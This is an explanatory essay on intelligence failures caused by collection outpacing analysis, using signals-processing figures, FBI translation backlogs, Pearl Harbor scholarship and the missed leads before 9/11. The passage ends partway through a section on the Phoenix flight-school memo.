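# Intelligence failures when collection outpaces analysis

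## How intelligence is gathered, sifted and read

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign states, armed groups and other possible threats, and tell their governments what it means. Collection is obtaining raw information, for example by intercepting messages, photographing sites from the air or running informants. Processing is decrypting, translating or indexing that information so that a person can read it. Analysis is judging what the information means and what is likely to happen. The term "intelligence failure" usually refers to an attack or upheaval that surprises a government whose agencies should have foreseen it.

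The political scientist Richard Betts observed in a 1980 article in *Political Science Quarterly* that most major wars since 1939 had begun with surprise attacks, and that in most of these the victims already held substantial evidence of the coming strike. Young argued in *Too Much Information* (2013) that US agencies had collected so much that their analysts could no longer pick out what mattered, and that collecting still more would make the country less secure. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts had instead traced the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", and much less to analysts who missed relevant data. Each explanation may fit some attacks and not others, so it helps to ask how far the evidence got between collectors and leaders in each case.

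The famous failures are also a lopsided sample, so they cannot show how often warning fails. A good warning may lead the attacker to call off the attack, and Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that a non-event attracts no attention. Secrecy also hides many of the details.

### The path of one message

Suppose a man in France telephones a man in Yemen and tells him, in Arabic, that the wedding has moved to Thursday, using "wedding" as code for an attack. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) gives a simplified model of how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, handles such calls. The agency extracts items from a stream of traffic, filters them, stores what it keeps, analyzes some of that and disseminates the results.

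Before agencies can intercept the call, policymakers set intelligence priorities and the agencies plan their collection around them, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works*. According to NSA's *The National Security Agency* (2013), staff then identify a foreign person or organization likely to have the wanted information, work out who that person talks to and by what means, find the network that carries the traffic, and look for a weak point where they can tap it. There will be no intercept if nobody has ranked the two men's group as a concern or if the men only meet in person.

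Modern networks mix many people's traffic on one fiber or radio channel, so the equipment at the tap has to scan everything that passes to pick out anything. Software separates the stream into items, such as one call or one email, and compares each with a discriminant, the National Research Council's term for a precise description of what to keep. The discriminant "All telephone calls from France to Yemen" would catch the wedding call, but one that named a single phone number would catch it only if the agency already knew one of the two numbers. The system discards everything else within minutes or hours, without anyone seeing it.

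A narrow discriminant, or filter, produces targeted collection, which gathers the communications or records of chosen people or accounts. A very broad one produces bulk collection, which gathers the records of a whole population, most of whom are not suspects, for later searching. The difference is one of degree and depends more on the proportion of irrelevant people in the database than on its size. Narrow filters leave less to read but miss callers nobody had heard of, whose records a broad filter may keep along with a great many others.

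In 2013 the NSA cited a figure of 1,826 petabytes for the internet's daily traffic (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). It said it touched about 1.6 percent of this traffic and selected 0.025 percent of that part for review. The selected data was therefore 0.0004 percent of all traffic (the agency printed a figure ten times smaller), but it still came to about 7,000 gigabytes a day.

If the call gets through the filter, it goes into a government database. Analysts search the database rather than read all of it. In a terrorism investigation, they generally start from a seed, such as a phone number that earlier intelligence has tied to a possible threat, and look for whatever connects to it. They can also set up standing queries that run every day on their active targets. If neither man's phone turns up in any search, the call may stay in the database unheard.

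Next, someone who understands Arabic has to review the material. Detailed public figures on this stage exist for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which collects foreign-language recordings in terrorism and counterintelligence cases. *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, reports that the bureau had collected 2.59 million hours of such audio since fiscal year 2002 and had not reviewed 27 percent of it, about 708,000 hours. The FBI's planning standard was that one full-time linguist could review 1,000 hours of audio a year, so the unreviewed recordings would have taken one person about 700 years. The bureau had 1,338 linguists, but new material kept arriving, and hiring a contract linguist took 16 months on average.

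Some of the delayed recordings were ones the FBI had marked as urgent. Its policy allowed 24 hours for reviewing high-priority recordings, but three of the eight field offices that auditors tested in April 2005 had missed that deadline. When an office's storage system filled up, it deleted old sessions in a set order, whether or not anyone had listened to them. Copies went to an archive, but staff then found it hard to tell which ones a linguist had heard. In the first audit, a year earlier, three of eight offices had al-Qaeda sessions that the system might have deleted before review. The 2005 follow-up found no deletions of unreviewed terrorism recordings, but at six of eight offices the system had deleted and archived unreviewed counterintelligence recordings.

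Leaving a recording unheard is not always a mistake, though. The FBI told the auditors that most of the counterintelligence backlog was probably static, unintelligible sound, or material it was keeping in case later information pointed to it, but it could not say how much. The Department of Justice (2010) told Congress that the bureau's policy was to review all of its counterterrorism audio, but that it had too much counterintelligence audio to review and so ranked it by likely value. The FBI and the inspector general also disagreed about what counts as unread. Savage (2009) reported in *F.B.I. Is Slow to Translate Intelligence, Report Says* that the inspector general counted 7.2 million electronic files from counterterrorism investigations as unreviewed, while the FBI replied that its analysts increasingly used computer searches to find the important files and did not open each one by hand.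 The inspector general gave no example of a suspect whom the FBI had detected late because of the backlog. The figures establish a risk, but they do not show that any attack succeeded because a recording went unheard.

A linguist may also hear the call and miss its meaning. "Wedding" is easy to translate, but a hurried listener might well take the word literally and mark the call as not pertinent. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General noted that linguists are the first line of analysis for foreign-language material because speakers who suspect a wiretap use coded words and hints.

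Translators can also mistakenly report an attack. In August 1964 US officials believed that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin for the second time in three days, and Congress responded with a resolution that opened the way to a much larger war. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a study by the NSA historian Hanyok, concluded that the second attack never happened. One intercept that appeared to discuss the battle was about towing two patrol boats away for repairs. The Vietnamese term translated as "military operations" can also mean "long movement", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf of Tonkin Never Actually Occurred* (2008).

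Once translated into English, the wedding call is one line among an analyst's search results. The National Research Council illustrates the analyst's difficulty with a made-up table of call records. One call in the table is probably a pizza order. In two others, one phone calls a second, and nineteen seconds after they hang up, the second phone calls a third, so somebody may be relaying a message. Neither of those two calls looks suspicious by itself.

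In practice the two halves may sit in different databases. Washabaugh, a former CIA manager, describes an analyst who spends 80 percent of her time on chores like typing the same name and phone number into one system after another, because security rules keep the systems apart. Washabaugh now works for a company that develops machine-learning software for government, and so has an interest in the diagnosis. More reports also do not always mean more evidence. If two agencies pass on a story from the same informant, an analyst may take the second report for independent confirmation, a mistake Young discusses as circular reporting.

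In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Pate-Cornell (2015) treat when to warn as a decision in its own right. An analyst who begins to suspect an attack can alert the principal decision-maker immediately, with little evidence, or wait until she knows more, by which time it may be too late.

### What reaches the principal

A principal is the person or body that others act for and that is responsible for overseeing them. For American intelligence agencies, this is ultimately the president. In 2001, the president's daily brief contained six to eight fairly short articles on the subjects CIA staff judged most important that day. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated that September's attacks, explained that there was so much reporting that senior officials could see only a small fraction of it.

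The staff who write the brief are the last of several people who choose what the president reads. Others have already written the discriminant, decided which recordings to translate first, and judged whether the wedding call was worth a paragraph. The president cannot tell from the brief what they left out. Hanyok's other conclusion about the Gulf of Tonkin was that the way intercepts reached the Johnson administration kept its decision-makers from having "the complete and objective narrative of events". NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) quotes this conclusion in a partial rebuttal.

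A principal who distrusts the selection can ask for the raw material, but the results tend to be poor. Before the communist Tet offensive in South Vietnam in January 1968, many senior officials could not wait for processed intelligence and relied on raw reports. Kitchens writes in *Crisis and Intelligence* that they had more than they could absorb. Betts recalls that even as a junior National Security Council staff member, he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work. He adds that principals who are not experts struggle to judge between experts who disagree.

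### Signal, noise and overload

A few terms help describe how well such a system is working. "Signal" and "noise" are used in the study of surprise attack largely because of Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009, *Nuclear Heuristics*). The examples below all come from one imaginary day on which an agency stores 10,000 calls, two of which are relevant to a coming attack.

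| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A piece of information that bears on the event one needs to foresee | The call about the "wedding" |
| Noise | Information that is irrelevant or misleading about that event, however accurate it is | A call about a real wedding on the same Thursday |
| Base rate | The share of all collected items that are signals | 2 calls in 10,000, or 0.02 percent |
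| Hit rate | The share of signals that a filter or reader flags | Software flags one of the two: 50 percent |
| False alarm rate | The share of noise items that a filter or reader wrongly flags | It also flags 100 of the other 9,998: about 1 percent |
| Review capacity | The number of items the available readers can examine in a given time | Two linguists at 40 calls a day each: 80 calls |
| Overload | A state in which items needing review exceed review capacity, so that some are skipped, delayed or skimmed | 101 flagged calls for 80 places: at least 21 wait or get a hasty hearing |

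When an event is very rare, a person who never warns of it will nearly always be right. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war that colleagues brought him, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

False alarms take time to read, and they can also make later warnings less persuasive. The Israeli command thought an attack more probable in May 1973 than it did that October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. Chief of Staff Elazar had been wrong in May and later complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, so he failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right.

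### Five ways to fail

After an attack, people tend to say that the government "had the information", which can describe several different situations.

1. Nobody collected the signal. The two men met in person, or the filter discarded their call.
2. An agency collected the signal, but nobody read it. The call sat in a database, or in a queue for translation.
3. Somebody read it, but nobody connected it with other signals. The linguist noted a wedding, and a colleague elsewhere knew that the man in Yemen built bombs.
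4. Somebody understood it, but did not pass it on. The analyst saw the danger and waited for more proof, or told an office that had no power to act.
5. The warning reached people who could act, and they did not act on it.

Strictly speaking, only unread material counts as overload. But large volumes can also contribute to the failure to connect related items, because the items lie further apart and each gets less attention, and to the failure to pass a warning on, because a briefing has room for only a few reports. Volume was part of the problem before the Tet offensive. The intelligence pointed to coordinated attacks on a larger scale than before and mentioned many of the places the communists later attacked, but the many fragmentary and conflicting reports weakened the warnings. Kitchens also blames a fixed belief that the communists would not risk everything on a general offensive, and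 the distraction of North Korea's seizure of an American ship, the Pueblo, a week earlier. It is hard to say how much a smaller volume of reports would have helped.

Signals can also go unconnected when there is no overload. Betts notes that in October 1973 officials disregarded plainly visible indicators of war because finished intelligence had already judged war unlikely. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, decision-makers made nearly the opposite mistake by following the latest raw data and neglecting the refined analyses. Betts thought inaction at the top was the most common source of disaster. In a passage that Kitchens quotes, he attributes the crucial mistakes most often to the decision-makers who receive intelligence, occasionally to analysts and seldom to collectors.

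Unclear responsibility can produce any of the five. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling included among the ingredients of surprise the contingencies that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of". He also listed procrastination, decisions prolonged by internal disagreement, and people who wait until they are certain the crisis has come, by which time they have usually missed their chance.

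## Pearl Harbor, 1941

On December 7, 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its base on Oahu, Hawaii, and killed more than 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's most secret diplomatic telegrams for over a year, and senior officials in Washington expected war within days. A joint committee of Congress later asked how the surprise had been possible "with some of the finest intelligence available in our history". David Kahn (1991), a historian of codebreaking, gives an answer in *Why Weren't We Warned?* that contradicts the best-known one, Roberta Wohlstetter's.

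### What Washington and Hawaii held

MAGIC was the cover name for intelligence from decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages. The best of it came from PURPLE, a machine cipher that Japan's embassies used and that US Army codebreakers solved in September 1940. They could read most PURPLE messages within hours. Consulates used simpler codes, but these took longer to read because the codebreakers had to work out a new key for each day. Messages in the main consular series took about a week to reach their readers, and 10 to 15 percent were never solved. Qualified translators were scarce, and the Americans solved and translated 50 to 75 messages a day. Intelligence officers carried the most important ones in locked briefcases to the president, a few cabinet members and the military chiefs, then took them back and burned them.

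According to *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), an NSA history of the Navy's codebreakers, Washington sent no MAGIC material directly to the Pacific commanders after July 1941, including Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet in Hawaii. It withheld the material partly to protect the source and partly to keep the job of evaluating diplomacy in the capital.

On November 22 the Army translated a telegram in which Tokyo told its Washington embassy that without an agreement by November 29, "things are automatically going to happen". On December 3 the Navy translated an order to the embassy to burn most of its codes. Both messages pointed to war without indicating where Japan would attack, and Tokyo had not told its ambassadors about the raid. An official could reasonably read them as signs of an attack in Southeast Asia, which Japan also attacked.

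On September 24, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the Pearl Harbor anchorage into smaller areas and report which ships lay in each. The Army translated the request on October 9, but it stayed in Washington. In hindsight, the request looks like planning for a bombing raid. Officials at the time thought it showed how thorough Japanese intelligence was, or that Tokyo wanted shorter telegrams. Kahn points out that Japanese consuls were also reporting on ships in the Philippines, Panama, San Francisco, San Diego and Seattle.

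Kimmel had his own source on the Japanese navy, a radio intelligence unit in Hawaii under Commander Joseph Rochefort. It could not read the main naval code, so it worked from call signs, the pattern of who was calling whom, and bearings on transmitters. On November 26 its sister unit in the Philippines placed all the carriers of Japan's First and Second Fleets in home waters. After that day nobody intercepted a signal they could attribute to the carrier force. Rochefort's unit told Kimmel that it did not know where four of the carriers were, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. The Office of Naval Intelligence in Washington concluded on December 1 that they were still at home. It had grounds for this guess, because the carriers had also gone silent in February and July, and both times they had turned out to be near Japan.

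The Navy Department's message to its Pacific commanders on November 27 began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." Kimmel received it at once, and it needed no decrypting. *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University, reproduces the text, which lists the expected landing sites as the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (the neck of land north of Malaya) or possibly Borneo. Kimmel was to take up a defensive deployment in preparation for the Navy's war plan. A commander in Hawaii could take this to mean that the war would start several thousand miles to his west.

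Two more warnings came on the morning of the attack. A destroyer reported a submarine off the harbor. According to Navy Secretary Frank Knox's report, in the hearings of the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, Admiral Claude Bloch considered whether this might be the start of an attack but dismissed the idea because there had been a number of such contacts recently. At 7:02, less than an hour before the first bombs fell, two Army privates at a radar station in northern Oahu saw a large group of aircraft about 130 miles out. They telephoned the information center, where an inexperienced lieutenant, who was expecting American bombers from California, told them not to worry about it.

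### Wohlstetter's argument

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the research organization RAND, tried to reconstruct how all this had looked to the people who had it before they knew the outcome. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) starts from the claim that the government had abundant warning, in "a mass and variety of signals".

American intelligence had far more material pointing away from Pearl Harbor than toward it. Some of it suggested that Japan would advance south, and some that it would attack Siberia. Much of this material was accurate. Japan was preparing to invade the Philippines and Malaya, and every accurate report of those preparations made an attack on Hawaii look less likely.

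The useful intelligence was also scattered across different agencies. Some of it moved slowly through the bureaucracy, and secrecy kept some from people who could have used it. Nobody at the center had combined it. *Uncertain Oracle*, an Army intelligence history, repeats the point that no person or agency ever held all the signals at once.

Readers then relied on what they already believed to decide which pieces mattered. American officials underestimated the risks Japan's leaders would take. Someone who expected a southward advance would see a convoy off Indochina as important and assume that a silent carrier was in port. In a later paper on Pearl Harbor and the Cuban missile crisis, excerpted by SKMurphy, Wohlstetter wrote that signals are especially hard to hear "when you are listening for the wrong signal".

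After the attack, it was easier to tell which evidence had mattered. Roberta Wohlstetter compares the historian to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first and then easily spots the clues. People forget the background confusion soonest, so most accounts make the signals look clearer than they did to anyone in 1941.

Wohlstetter concluded that no intelligence, including codebreaking, will remove uncertainty, and that plans have to work without certainty. She wanted governments to prepare a finer range of responses so that they could act sensibly on ambiguous information. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) also uses Pearl Harbor to argue against planning as though a clear warning will come.

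Volume is only part of the explanation in Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, though people often cite the book as a study of information overload. Fifty to 75 translated messages a day is a lot for a secretary of state but not very many for an intelligence staff. Her argument would still largely hold with half as many messages, provided the same proportion suggested a Japanese move south and the same people read them with the same expectations.

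Thomas Schelling's foreword emphasizes expectation even more. He thought few governments had ever been more alert to coming trouble, but "We just expected wrong." He saw the danger as "a poverty of expectations", meaning a routine obsession with a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely. Planners assume that what is unfamiliar is improbable, so they don't consider it seriously. He added that a good deterrent can also make a superb target. President Roosevelt had moved the fleet to Hawaii in 1940 to restrain Japan. The fleet's commander, Admiral James Richardson, protested that this exposed the ships to the Japanese navy, and Roosevelt had him relieved in January 1941.

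Richardson's protest also weakens Schelling's argument, because it shows that some people did imagine the attack. So did Major General Martin and Rear Admiral Bellinger, whose March 1941 study of Hawaii's air defenses said a fast raiding force might reach Hawaiian waters without any warning from intelligence. In January, the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, had passed on a story from Peru's minister there that Japan planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble came. The National WWII Museum notes that the United States had no adequate means in Japan of checking the report and no central agency to weigh it. In December, no one in authority gave the idea of an attack enough weight to act on it.

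### Were there any good signals?

Kahn rejects the first step of Wohlstetter's argument, writing that "There were no true signals." Japan never radioed anyone to announce an attack on Pearl Harbor, no radio message to the strike force mentioned one, and no diplomat or consul knew of the plan, so codebreakers had nothing to find. Kahn counts 59 intercepts on ship movements in the Philippines between August 1 and December 6, against 20 on Hawaii. An analyst relying on those counts would have expected an attack on Manila. He thinks Japan succeeded because its security was so tight. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion from the Japanese side and credits deception and radio security with letting the force approach undetected.

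Wohlstetter and Kahn disagree partly about the word "signal". The request for a grid of the anchorage plainly counts as one for Wohlstetter, but Kahn wants a clear indication, which the request was not. They also disagree about whether noise hid the warning or the signals were too weak to give one. Suppose someone had removed every irrelevant message from the pile in early December. If Oahu would then have stood out, the noise had been hiding it. If the remaining messages would still have fitted Manila or Singapore about as well, the signals were weak, and better sorting would not have helped much.

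Ariel Levite took the second view. Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, and argues that the Americans were surprised in December because they lacked good signals, and forewarned in June because they had them. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Rochefort's unit switched its effort to JN-25, the Japanese navy's main operational code, and months of work enabled it to read some of the traffic. From this it concluded that Japan was preparing a major attack on the American base at Midway. The American fleet was waiting, and its aircraft sank four Japanese carriers. Station HYPO, a site on the unit's history, stresses that the commanders understood the unit's estimates and acted on them.

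Midway is good evidence that specific information can get through to commanders. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong in December 1941, because expectations had changed along with the signals. By June 1942 the United States was at war, and nobody needed persuading that Japanese carriers might cross the Pacific. Rochefort felt personally responsible for having missed the first attack. A follower of Schelling could say that the Navy read its signals well at Midway because Pearl Harbor had corrected its expectations. Telling whether better signals or better expectations made the difference would require a case in which the signals were equally good but the expectations were still wrong.

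### The messages nobody read until 1945

The Japanese naval messages that the Americans collected before Pearl Harbor are the nearest thing to a case of collection outpacing analysis. Between early September and December 4, 1941, Navy stations in Hawaii, Guam and the Philippines intercepted 26,581 messages in JN-25 and several lesser systems. Parker found that the Navy read none of these systems' messages as they came in. Kahn puts the readable part of a JN-25 message at 10 to 15 percent. Codebreakers went back to the stored messages after the war and decrypted them in 1945 and 1946.

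Some of the Japanese messages were startling. On October 28 the carrier fleet's staff arranged for crews to work night and day on torpedoes meant to run near the surface, which suits a shallow harbor. A November 4 message concerned torpedoes that two carrier divisions were to fire at anchored battleships in an exercise. Other messages ordered practice in refueling at sea and had carriers load fuel oil in drums, so the target was evidently far away. On November 30 Tokyo sent the strike force a weather report that included the wind at a place it called AI, which the Americans later identified as Oahu.

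Parker believes that reading the messages in time would have revealed both the missing carriers and their objective, and that the warning might have averted the disaster. Kahn replies that this too is hindsight, since none of the messages names Pearl Harbor. Parker's selection gives Kahn some support, because Parker knew what he was looking for when he chose the 72 naval messages he prints. Even if all of them are signals, they make up about one in 370 of the total. An analyst in November 1941 would have had to notice the torpedo drill and the fuel drums among thousands of routine movements.

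Still, the naval messages were much better evidence than anything in MAGIC. The grid request had half a dozen possible explanations, but very few could account for a carrier force practicing torpedo runs on anchored battleships and carrying extra fuel for a long voyage. The American battleships in the Pacific were based at Pearl Harbor. If the Office of Naval Intelligence had been able to read these messages, it could hardly have kept assuming that the carriers were idle in home waters. Kahn and Levite seem to be right that nothing in the traffic officials had read by December 6 singled out Oahu, but American files also held good signals in messages that no one could read at the time.

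Overload did play a part, but at an earlier stage than the one Wohlstetter described. Navy codebreakers in Washington shared the diplomatic traffic with the Army, but it still nearly overwhelmed them and left little time for JN-25. About two thirds of the Navy's officer codebreakers were in Washington, with twelve in Hawaii and nine in the Philippines. Hawaii had no means of attacking JN-25 and mailed its intercepts to Washington. Laurance Safford, who ran the codebreaking section, complained in 1940 that he had only 55 of the 75 people he was allowed. The chief of naval operations thought the main obstacle was finding suitable recruits, since many reservists did not want to leave civilian jobs. Parker also blames priorities. The scarce staff worked on the diplomatic telegrams because these were readable and the highest officials wanted them.

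Some of the diplomatic evidence was also translated too late to be useful. On December 2 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu whether the warships in port had anti-torpedo nets. The Army translated the question on December 30. The consulate replied on December 6 that it believed the battleships had none, and the Army translated that reply on December 8.

### Whether the odds justified an alarm

This argument leaves open what a sensible analyst should have done with the evidence that people did read. An analyst can think an attack on Oahu unlikely and still be right to warn of one if the loss would be enormous and the precautions easy to take. Blum and Pate-Cornell tried to quantify this for an imaginary analyst in the Navy's War Plans Division, starting on November 27.

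One study divided the Pacific into triangles 648 nautical miles on a side and tracked the probability that the Japanese carrier force was in each one, in half-day steps. The force had six possible targets and orders either to proceed at once or to take its time. The study used documents from the period to estimate what officials would have believed. It started the carriers at Sasebo, in Japan, with certainty, because naval intelligence had read the report of November 26 that way. After the breakdown of talks and reports of Japanese task forces, the estimated probability that the target was Manila Bay was 85.5 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for Oahu.

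The only new evidence after that was radio silence. Blum and Pate-Cornell put the chance of hearing nothing at 80 percent if the force was in home waters or on the open ocean, 50 percent if it was near one of the targets, and 20 percent off China or among Japan's mid-Pacific islands, where American analysts expected plenty of radio chatter. They also allowed for the chance that the listening stations were not working. On these figures, silence was equally likely whether the fleet was in port or far out at sea, but it was evidence against a fleet closing on Manila, which should have reached waters with more radio traffic after a few days. Each silent half-day therefore shifted some probability toward two other possibilities, that the carriers were bound for Manila but in no hurry, or that they were hurrying to Oahu. The Office of Naval Intelligence had decided that the carriers were at home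 and gave too little thought to the alternatives.

Even by December 6, the model gave a probability of only about 2.5 percent for a raid on Oahu within the next seven days. Yet it produced an alert for Oahu on December 2, when the probability was too small to show on Blum and Pate-Cornell's graph, because they had assigned a loss of 1 to an unwarned strike on Oahu and only 0.00001 to an alert. They assumed that the fleet needed two days' notice, and they discounted later losses by 1.5 percent a day because American commanders wanted to put off war while reinforcements arrived. Without the discounting, these values make an alert worthwhile once the chance of a strike within the notice period exceeds one in 100,000. If the loss from an alert had been set at 0.01, the threshold would have been 1 percent, and even on December 5 the model gave a probability of only about half a percent for the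 next four days.

The conclusion that a warning was justified depends heavily on the ratio between the cost of sending the fleet to sea and the cost of losing it. Blum and Pate-Cornell found no documents that compared the two, and they say their figures rest on their own sense of history. They also point out that an analyst cannot use the method to discover that her starting beliefs are wrong. Manila was considered so much more likely a target at the outset that it would have taken more than ten days of silence for Oahu to become the more likely one.

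A threshold of one in 100,000 would probably have sent the fleet to sea in February and July too, when the carriers had also gone quiet. The model includes the direct losses from each alert, such as missed training, but not the trust that a commander loses in an analyst after the second or third false alert. Admiral Bloch had heard so many false reports of submarines that he did not believe the real one.

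## The September 11 attacks, 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen hijackers from al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist network, seized four American airliners. They crashed two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon; the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. About 3,000 people died. The House and Senate intelligence committees investigated jointly the following year. The Joint Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2002) reports that the agencies had gathered a great deal of valuable intelligence on bin Laden, but none that identified the time, place and specific nature of the attacks. By the strict standard David Kahn applied to Pearl Harbor, there was again no true signal. The agencies did have clearly relevant information, especially when put together, and most of the findings concern why nobody had done so.

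Officials expected an attack somewhere. The NSA reported at least 33 communications in 2001 that suggested an attack might be imminent, and some officials had never seen so much threat reporting. Few of the reports gave specifics. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, leaves open whether these warnings were related to the September 11 plot.

### Two hijackers in the files

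U.S. intelligence agencies knew more about Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar than about the other hijackers. In early 1999 the NSA found al-Hazmi's full name while analyzing communications involving a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. It did not pass the name on because the material fell below its threshold for reporting, which depended partly on how many intercepts were waiting. Late that year it picked up the first names Khaled and Nawaf and reported them, without linking Nawaf to al-Hazmi. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* explains that the information needed to identify Nawaf was in the NSA's own database. But the NSA thought its job was to respond to other agencies' requests, and none had asked it to identify him.

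In January 2000 CIA officers watched al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi at a gathering of suspected al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, and learned that al-Mihdhar had an American visa. The officers lost track of them in Bangkok. On January 15 both men arrived in Los Angeles, and on March 5 an overseas CIA station cabled headquarters that al-Hazmi had made the trip. Until late August 2001, nobody at the CIA asked to add either name to the watchlist that keeps suspects out of the United States.

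The 9/11 Commission found that several people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit had opened the cable when it arrived. This contradicted earlier accounts that pointed to overload. CIA Director George Tenet had told the Joint Inquiry that the station had labeled the cable "information only" and that "nobody read that cable." A former head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had said his officers were handling too much at once and were already watchlisting about 150 people that month.

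The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) adds that between January and March 2000, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel. It doesn't show how many of them opened the March cable. The inspector general blamed the failure to watchlist the men on excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and mismanagement. CIA officers objected in the *Joint Response to OIG Report* that they had found serious problems with almost every charge they had been able to research. However, the inspector general's report is not the only evidence that someone had opened the March cable.

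Even officials who read the cables could miss the lead. In May 2001 a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the 9/11 Commission calls John, reviewed the cables from early 2000 for clues to where the next attack might come. They included the information about al-Mihdhar's visa and al-Hazmi's flight. John concluded that "something bad was definitely up," but he was thinking about Southeast Asia and did not check whether either man was in the United States.

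John later asked an FBI analyst, whom the Commission calls Mary, to review the material again in her free time. She began on July 24, found the March cable on August 21 and immediately understood its significance. The next day, immigration officials told her and a colleague that al-Mihdhar had left the country and returned on July 4. Mary had found the cable in four weeks of spare time, so the volume of traffic had not made it impossible to find. John had seen much the same papers in May, but with a different question in mind.

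The FBI then looked for the men without much urgency. Headquarters sent its New York office a request to follow up and marked it "Routine," which gave the office 30 days. New York assigned it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. A more experienced agent, who was investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, asked to join the search. Headquarters refused because of "the wall," the rules on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators. The 9/11 Commission found that headquarters had misunderstood the rules and that the agent could have taken part.

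The FBI had also missed an earlier chance because the CIA had not shared what it knew. In 2000 the two men were in frequent contact with an FBI informant in San Diego, who mentioned a Nawaf and a Khalid to the agent handling him. The agent said he had asked for their surnames, but the informant never supplied them and the agent saw no reason to press. He testified that if he had known what the CIA knew, he would have used every available investigative technique. The Joint Inquiry thought this was perhaps the best chance anyone had to unravel the plot, but acknowledged that the likely result was a matter of speculation. Al-Mihdhar had also telephoned the Middle East facility from inside the United States, but no one worked out where he was calling from. Officials later cited this gap to defend new surveillance programs.

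### What nobody had read or translated

The agencies had also left a good deal of material unread. By September 2001 the NSA had about 1,500 formal requirements, or standing requests for information, which it had broken down into almost 200,000 specific items its customers wanted. A list that long is little help to an analyst deciding what to skip. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, told the Joint Inquiry that terrorism was the agency's top priority and that "We had about five number one priorities." Some NSA analysts said these demands kept them from looking into certain subjects as deeply as they wanted.

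Few people were available to do the analysis. The Counterterrorist Center had three full-time analysts on al-Qaeda from 1998 to 2000 and five after that, and the FBI had one strategic analyst on the subject. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, told the 9/11 Commission that he had two analysts studying the threats from Bin Ladin and wished there had been 500. The counts differ because the agencies classed their staff differently. In August 2001 the CIA's inspector general warned that the center's analysts had no time to spot trends.

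Translating Arabic was a particular bottleneck. Before the attacks, the FBI had neither reviewed nor translated 35 percent of the Arabic material it collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law governing national security wiretaps and searches inside the United States. The bureau expected that share to reach 41 percent in 2003 if it hired no more Arabic speakers. NSA linguists scanned their intercepts promptly but translated only the most important. They did most of this work with pencil and paper, and many kept private databases on index cards that counterterrorism analysts at other agencies could not search.

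The NSA intercepted the two best-known untranslated messages on September 10 and did not translate them until September 12. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in 2002 that they contained the phrases "tomorrow is zero hour" and "the match begins tomorrow." Hayden told the Joint Inquiry that people with terrorist connections believed something significant would happen on September 11. The speakers, unknown people abroad, gave no target, place or method, and the committees were unsure whether they were talking about the hijackings.

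A translator would have had to reach these messages within hours to make any difference. An immediate translation would have added a date to a warning officials had been hearing since the spring. The date would have been useful, but officials had also braced for an attack on July 4, and none came. The two messages would have given them no reason to guard American airports rather than embassies in the Persian Gulf.

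In September 2002 the FBI's computerized case system still listed 68,000 outstanding leads that its Counterterrorism Division had never assigned to anyone, some dating back to 1995. This is not a count of ignored warnings. The chief of the bureau's Radical Fundamentalist Unit told the Joint Inquiry that unassigned leads had not necessarily gone unhandled. Agents found the system so cumbersome that they also sent leads by email or on paper, and headquarters staff often dealt with those copies while the lead stayed open in the system. The count also came a year after the attacks, so it may include leads from the huge investigation that followed. Still, the FBI could not say how many leads it had completed, which is a serious failing in itself.

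### Phoenix and Minneapolis

On July 10, 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to headquarters and the New York office that Bin Ladin might be sending students to American flight schools. He wanted headquarters to list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other agencies and seek visa information on applicants. He later testified that he had expected the memo to go to "the bottom of the pile," and it did. Only three of the eight addressees remembered reading it before the attacks. Headquarters staff forwarded it to the office in Portland, Oregon, mainly because that office might have been investigating one of the men named in the memo.

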